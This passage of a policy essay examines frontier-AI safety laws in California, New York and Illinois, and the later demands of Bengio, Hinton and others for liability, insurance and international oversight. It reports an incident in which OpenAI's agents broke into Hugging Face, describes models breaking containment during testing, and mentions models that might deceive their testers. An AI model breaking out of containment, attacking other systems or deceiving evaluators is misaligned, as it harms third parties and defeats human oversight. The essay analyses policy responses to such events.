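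Some of the law's original backers were harsher. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies were following their safety commitments. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which had both co-sponsored SB 53, signed it, as did Bores. The signatories were asking for binding federal standards, so they had a reason to stress the failures of disclosure. Still, it is unusual for a law's sponsors to write, nine months after it takes effect, that the public lacks the information it was meant to provide.

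It is too early to judge the whistleblower protections, because the Attorney General has not yet published a summary of the reports. They may not cover a case that Duball reported, in which OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three confirmed having been the company's contact for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, in reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. SB 53 protects covered employees who take their concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to outside evaluators. If the state relies on outsiders to check what developers publish, the employees who know most about an incident may risk their jobs by helping those outsiders.

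The threat of a penalty is also untested. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) described a wider effort to monitor whether AI companies comply with California's laws, so a case under SB 53 could still come. Until one does, nobody knows how a court would read a vague framework, or whether a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would make a large developer keep its promises.

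## What the same researchers asked for afterwards

Bengio kept asking for liability and binding limits after SB 53 became law, and Hinton also asked for limits, which suggests that neither thought disclosure was enough. Within six weeks of Newsom signing the law, Bengio had proposed insurance against AI catastrophes, and both men had joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

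Anyone who demanded stricter rules after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been reacting to the attack. Demands from late 2025 are better evidence of what someone believed when endorsing SB 53 and RAISE. Most of the known demands from that period came from Bengio, so they are little evidence of whether Russell or Lessig still wanted liability.

### Bengio's insurance proposal

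On 6 November 2025, the *Financial Times* ran an article headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio". According to the newspaper's summary, Bengio had urged governments to make AI companies cover catastrophic outcomes and pay for safety research. Bengio (2025) was more cautious when he shared the article on social media that day. He wrote that liability insurance "could be an excellent market-based incentive" for safety and accountability and called it "an option worth considering", but did not say it should be compulsory.

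Whether insurance is compulsory matters because a company that expects never to pay for a catastrophe has no reason to buy it unless the law requires it. The summary explicitly mentioned compulsion, so Bengio had probably argued for it when he spoke to the newspaper. But in his own words, he only recommended a promising idea.

Even the cautious version is hard to reconcile with the view that courts should stay out of AI safety for now. A liability insurer pays when its customer owes someone compensation. If nobody could successfully sue an AI company over a disaster, the company would have no liability to insure, and no insurer would have reason to inspect its safety practices. Bengio was therefore relying on some kind of liability, but not necessarily the kind in SB 1047. Ordinary negligence law might have been enough, so the proposal doesn't show that he wanted the Attorney General to enforce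 a duty of care.

"Nuclear-style" is also ambiguous, because nuclear liability law both helps victims and limits what they can claim. The American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, requires the operator of a large reactor to buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed sum per reactor. Once that money runs out, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining victims. A similar law for AI would ensure that developers paid for a medium-sized disaster, but it would cap what they owed for the largest ones. Bengio did not mention a cap in the post, but he might not have objected to one, since he had accepted some liability protection when he signed the SB 813 letter that April.

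A shared fund would also have fewer contributors in AI than in nuclear power, since the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. If six developers each bought $1 billion of private cover and promised up to $20 billion more after an accident at any of them, the victims of one company's disaster could draw on $121 billion, about 12% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The arrangement might still make the industry safer, because each company could owe up to $20 billion for a rival's accident and so would have good reason to ask about its rivals' precautions.

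To price cover for AI, insurers would need to know how often things go wrong and what they cost, and they mostly lack that information. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the research centre CSIS, recommended that Congress prepare a layered scheme like Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages, but it put a federal database of AI incidents first, modelled on aviation's reporting system. Someone who wanted compulsory insurance therefore had a practical reason to support an incident-reporting law, although SB 53's reports are confidential and would not help insurers much.

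Insurance might also pay victims without making anyone more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in *Lawfare* that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards companies for reducing their risks. The Institute for Law & AI published a more hopeful reply, though its author recognised that insurers might simply protect their customers with legal manoeuvres. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, Bengio's idea would do little for safety standards, which were half the reason he gave for it.

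On the day the insurance article appeared, Bengio also told an audience in London that governments must require more transparency about how developers manage risk. Hersey (2025) reports in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* that he wanted governments to "simultaneously" give companies incentives to take the risks seriously. If that word, which is Hersey's, is a fair summary, it counts against the idea that Bengio wanted disclosure first and stronger rules later. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so legislators had no company disclosures or reports under it to study. He suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible model, and that act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks as well as document them.

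### Other demands before the attack

A week before Newsom signed SB 53, Bengio announced that he had signed a call for "red lines", limits on AI that no country or company should cross. CoinGeek reported that more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, and that they wanted the limits to be international and binding. Such limits would be prohibitions, closer to the ban on risky releases in the June text of RAISE than to anything in SB 53.

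The call to ban superintelligence followed on 22 October. Hinton joined it too, as BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) recalled. This is the clearest sign of what Hinton wanted in the months between the two state laws. But superintelligence did not exist in 2025, and a person could want to ban it while thinking that disclosure was the right rule for the models that did. The call shows that neither man thought disclosure would be enough for every future system, but not whether they still wanted developers to be held responsible in court for existing ones.

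The declarations are good evidence that Bengio and Hinton had not come to believe that disclosure alone was enough, but they don't show whether the two scientists had been making political calculations. An international declaration doesn't need a governor's approval. If Bengio and Hinton had asked for less in California and New York for political reasons, we would expect them to ask for more in the declarations, and they did. But people who simply support any proposal that seems likely to reduce the danger could be expected to do the same.

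Bengio also asked for more disclosure than SB 53 provided. On the same day in October, he and the AI governance researcher Charlotte Stix warned in *TIME* about the powerful models that companies use internally, often without outsiders knowing. Bengio summarised their argument as a case for transparency and "effective public oversight". Under SB 53, only the state sees developers' summaries of the risk from this internal use.

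Bengio's next article for TIME, *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, published on 11 December 2025, described models that might help a novice build a biological weapon, find previously unknown security flaws, or deceive the people testing them. He wanted "both policy and technical solutions" and urged citizens to get involved in the laws their governments were passing. But he named no law and didn't mention liability or insurance. His more detailed suggestions were about building AI that is safe by design, the aim of LawZero, the non-profit he had founded that year.

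Hochul had sent out her rewrite of RAISE only two days earlier. Bengio had probably finished writing by then, and a paragraph about New York would have been of little use to general readers in another country. But if he had cared most about liability, the article gave him a large audience and an obvious chance to say so. It suggests that he wanted governments to act and had no strong preference about how.

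Bengio published an essay the same day. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* grouped the catastrophic risks into chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of control to rogue AI. Lawsuits could deter a company from helping to cause chaos or a loss of control. They would be much less use against a government that used AI to entrench itself, or a company so powerful that no court could restrain it. This may be partly why Bengio was by now talking more about international rules than about state courts.

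Early in 2026, shortly before that year's International AI Safety Report came out, Bengio told Transformer that AI was improving much faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He thought countries would see that an international agreement was in their interest, as they had with nuclear weapons, because each would want the others to follow some rules. SB 53 had been in force for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge it fairly. Bengio was already considering measures that went well beyond it, months before the attack on Hugging Face.

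### Illinois brings back audits

Legislators were also moving towards stricter rules before the attack. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, according to BillTrack50, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, two weeks before OpenAI announced what its agents had done. The law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and main duties of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

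The Illinois law's main addition is the audit requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing results. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That is two years earlier than the audits in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have started.

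Nobody had the job of settling the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, so an auditor would have been useful there. Audits would do less about a framework that promises very little, since a company could apparently pass by keeping those promises. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of the Illinois law's most distinctive features includes stronger rules on internal whistleblower reports and a ban on local AI regulation, but not a duty of care. Illinois has therefore made companies' promises easier to check without setting a minimum for what they must promise.

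The effect could reach well beyond Illinois. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that has to pay for an audit for Illinois will have the results ready when officials in Sacramento or Albany ask questions. The ban on local rules keeps requirements uniform, but it also means a city such as Chicago can no longer try anything stricter.

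It is unclear whether Bengio, Hinton, Russell or Lessig supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, and an endorsement would be weak evidence of their views on liability. The California working group had recommended outside verification as part of its case for disclosure, so someone who wanted disclosure first would have liked the bill. Someone who wanted liability but was settling for the best bill available would have liked it too.

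### The letters of 2026

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced the attack, more than 1,000 AI workers called for safeguards that would allow the world to slow AI development. This was much more than AI company employees had asked for when they backed SB 1047 in 2024. The workers saw a "real risk" that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, according to dpa's *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026). They argued that countries would have to act together because competition made it hard for any company or government to slow down alone.

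The signers also thought that the regulatory frameworks needed for such an acceleration did not yet exist. SB 53 had been in force for seven months by then, so they evidently did not think it was enough. But the models had become far stronger since 2025, and some had just attacked another company. A worker who had been content with SB 53 when Newsom signed it could therefore have signed this letter without having been wrong or insincere the year before.

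The same caution applies to the scientists' letter of 13 October 2026, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity*. Hinton and Bengio were among its 420 signers, as was David Danks, who had signed the SB 813 letter. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft it, told BetaKit that the group was concerned about "AI models breaking containment during testing". So the incidents were the reason many of the 420 signed, but they don't explain Bengio's and Hinton's support well, because both had asked for tougher measures a year earlier.

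*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) makes three recommendations. First, anyone developing or testing models with strong hacking abilities should immediately contain them securely, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. Second, an international body should consult governments and experts, agree on best practices for giving such models more access, and record containment failures. Third, developers would have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

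Such a record would have closed the gap in SB 53 that the July attack exposed, because OpenAI would have had to report the escape regardless of what harm followed. The public would also eventually have learned about the escape from the body, without depending on what OpenAI chose to publish.

News coverage made the proposal sound stronger than it was. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the signers considered voluntary commitments inadequate, and BetaKit called the planned body a regulator. In the letter, the scientists wrote that developers "must" report containment failures, but they did not say who would punish a company that failed to, and they did not mention lawsuits, fines or insurance. They wanted transparency for "both learning and accountability purposes", and most of what they proposed was a better disclosure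 rule combined with agreed technical standards. Hinton and Bengio had signed a demand for disclosure after a serious failure, although they could have drafted or joined a demand for liability. This is fair evidence that they valued disclosure for its own sake, but not that they valued liability less, because the group was mostly computer scientists writing about a computer security problem.

Yann LeCun, who had opposed SB 1047, did not sign. According to Reuters, he thought the incidents were mainly engineering failures and had little to do with existential risk. The signers had tried to allow for that view. They wrote that the incidents could be seen as a sign that models need to behave more predictably or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and they called for work on both. Someone who fully agreed with LeCun's diagnosis could still want companies to report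 their engineering failures.

Some officials doubted that new institutions were necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate how companies test and release models and collect incident reports. His idea went further than the scientists' letter, because a body that regulates releases could presumably block them.

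Hinton sounded more drastic in November. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said there was "a significant chance" that AI could wipe out humanity, and that people were not putting nearly enough effort into preventing it. He questioned Anthropic's argument that a careful company should press on in case a less careful one gets there first. Kennedy placed him among those who want to slow everything down quickly, though he apparently said little about which rules would achieve that. The interview fits with his support in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence and adds almost nothing about liability.

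### Liability as an argument against regulation

By the autumn of 2026, calling for liability no longer reliably meant that someone wanted strict AI laws. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, complained that some people on the libertarian right had begun to present lawsuits as a reason not to regulate. His example was an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, which another investor, David Sacks, had promoted online. Marcus agreed with Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he did not see why that made regulation unnecessary, since aviation has both liability and regulation.

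Marcus had made the same argument long before the attack on Hugging Face. When he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies over any harm. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, which is too slow for many of the dangers, and that existing laws had gaps. Nobody knew, for example, how copyright applied to AI, or whether a law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts would also protect chatbots. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit is powerful. Marcus accepted that litigation should remain one of the tools, and by 2026 he counted Hawley as a firm supporter of both litigation and regulation.

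The stronger part of Marcus's argument is that lawsuits are slow. A lawsuit that ends in 2036 cannot help a company's engineers decide what to test this year, although a cautious company might change its behaviour as soon as it expects to be sued. Marcus went too far when he wrote that without suitable regulation "liability is pointless". Bonta may still win against OpenAI under laws that aren't about AI, although his case also shows the gaps Marcus had in mind.

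The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) made a related case in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calling liability after the fact "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as the only check on frontier AI. Society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. But if a company can be sued more easily over a danger it found than over one it never looked for, it has a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan wanted government institutions or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate properly. SB 1047 would have taken much the same approach, requiring tests and yearly audits as well as a duty of care.

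Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, replied to Marcus by listing how the government regulates other powerful industries, such as carmakers, drug companies and banks. It sets standards, checks that companies meet them, requires them to report incidents, and holds them liable for breaking the rules and for causing harm. SB 1047 had a version of each of these. SB 53 kept the incident reports and the penalties for breaking rules, and Illinois has since restored verification. No state has yet restored the standard of care or the liability for harm.

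Marcus shows that it is consistent to support disclosure rules, binding standards and liability together, though he was not one of the four professors who wrote to Newsom in 2024, and his views are not evidence of theirs. Bengio's record looks similar. Between September and November 2025, he was listed as a supporter of RAISE, signed a call for binding red lines and spoke in support of liability insurance. None of his known statements suggests that he saw these as alternatives.

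### A pact to slow down

By September 2026, the legislators behind the state laws were calling on the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Under it, the companies would limit how fast they develop more powerful models until safety research catches up, and third parties would verify compliance. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative who wrote SB 315, made the proposal, and Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed it.

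This was partly a response to the attack. OpenAI had also just announced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company labels "critical". The five legislators wrote that if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue, "much of our digital infrastructure" was at risk, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. They stressed that a pact would not replace laws or international action, but companies could start on one at once, while governments were still working.

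A pacing agreement would address the race to shorten tests, which Bores had warned about, because no company would lose customers by spending six months on tests if its rivals had to do the same.

A pacing agreement would also be voluntary, something Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig had warned against in 2024. Six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that same September, and Reuters noted that it had no formal enforcement mechanism. Marcus told Fox Business in October that such frameworks were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Independent verification would make a pacing agreement more credible than that accord, but a company caught cheating might face only embarrassment and the end of the deal.

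Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to limit output together. Hawley complained in September that AI executives who warned of catastrophe wanted an antitrust exemption "as a reward", and said Congress should make them liable instead. His suspicion of the companies' motives was reasonable, since a pause that protects the public could also protect the market leaders from newcomers. But liability alone would not remove the legal obstacle to a joint slowdown.

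Wiener's office named no researchers among the proposal's supporters. Hinton wants to slow AI down, which is close to the proposal's purpose, but he could still distrust an agreement that the companies negotiate among themselves.
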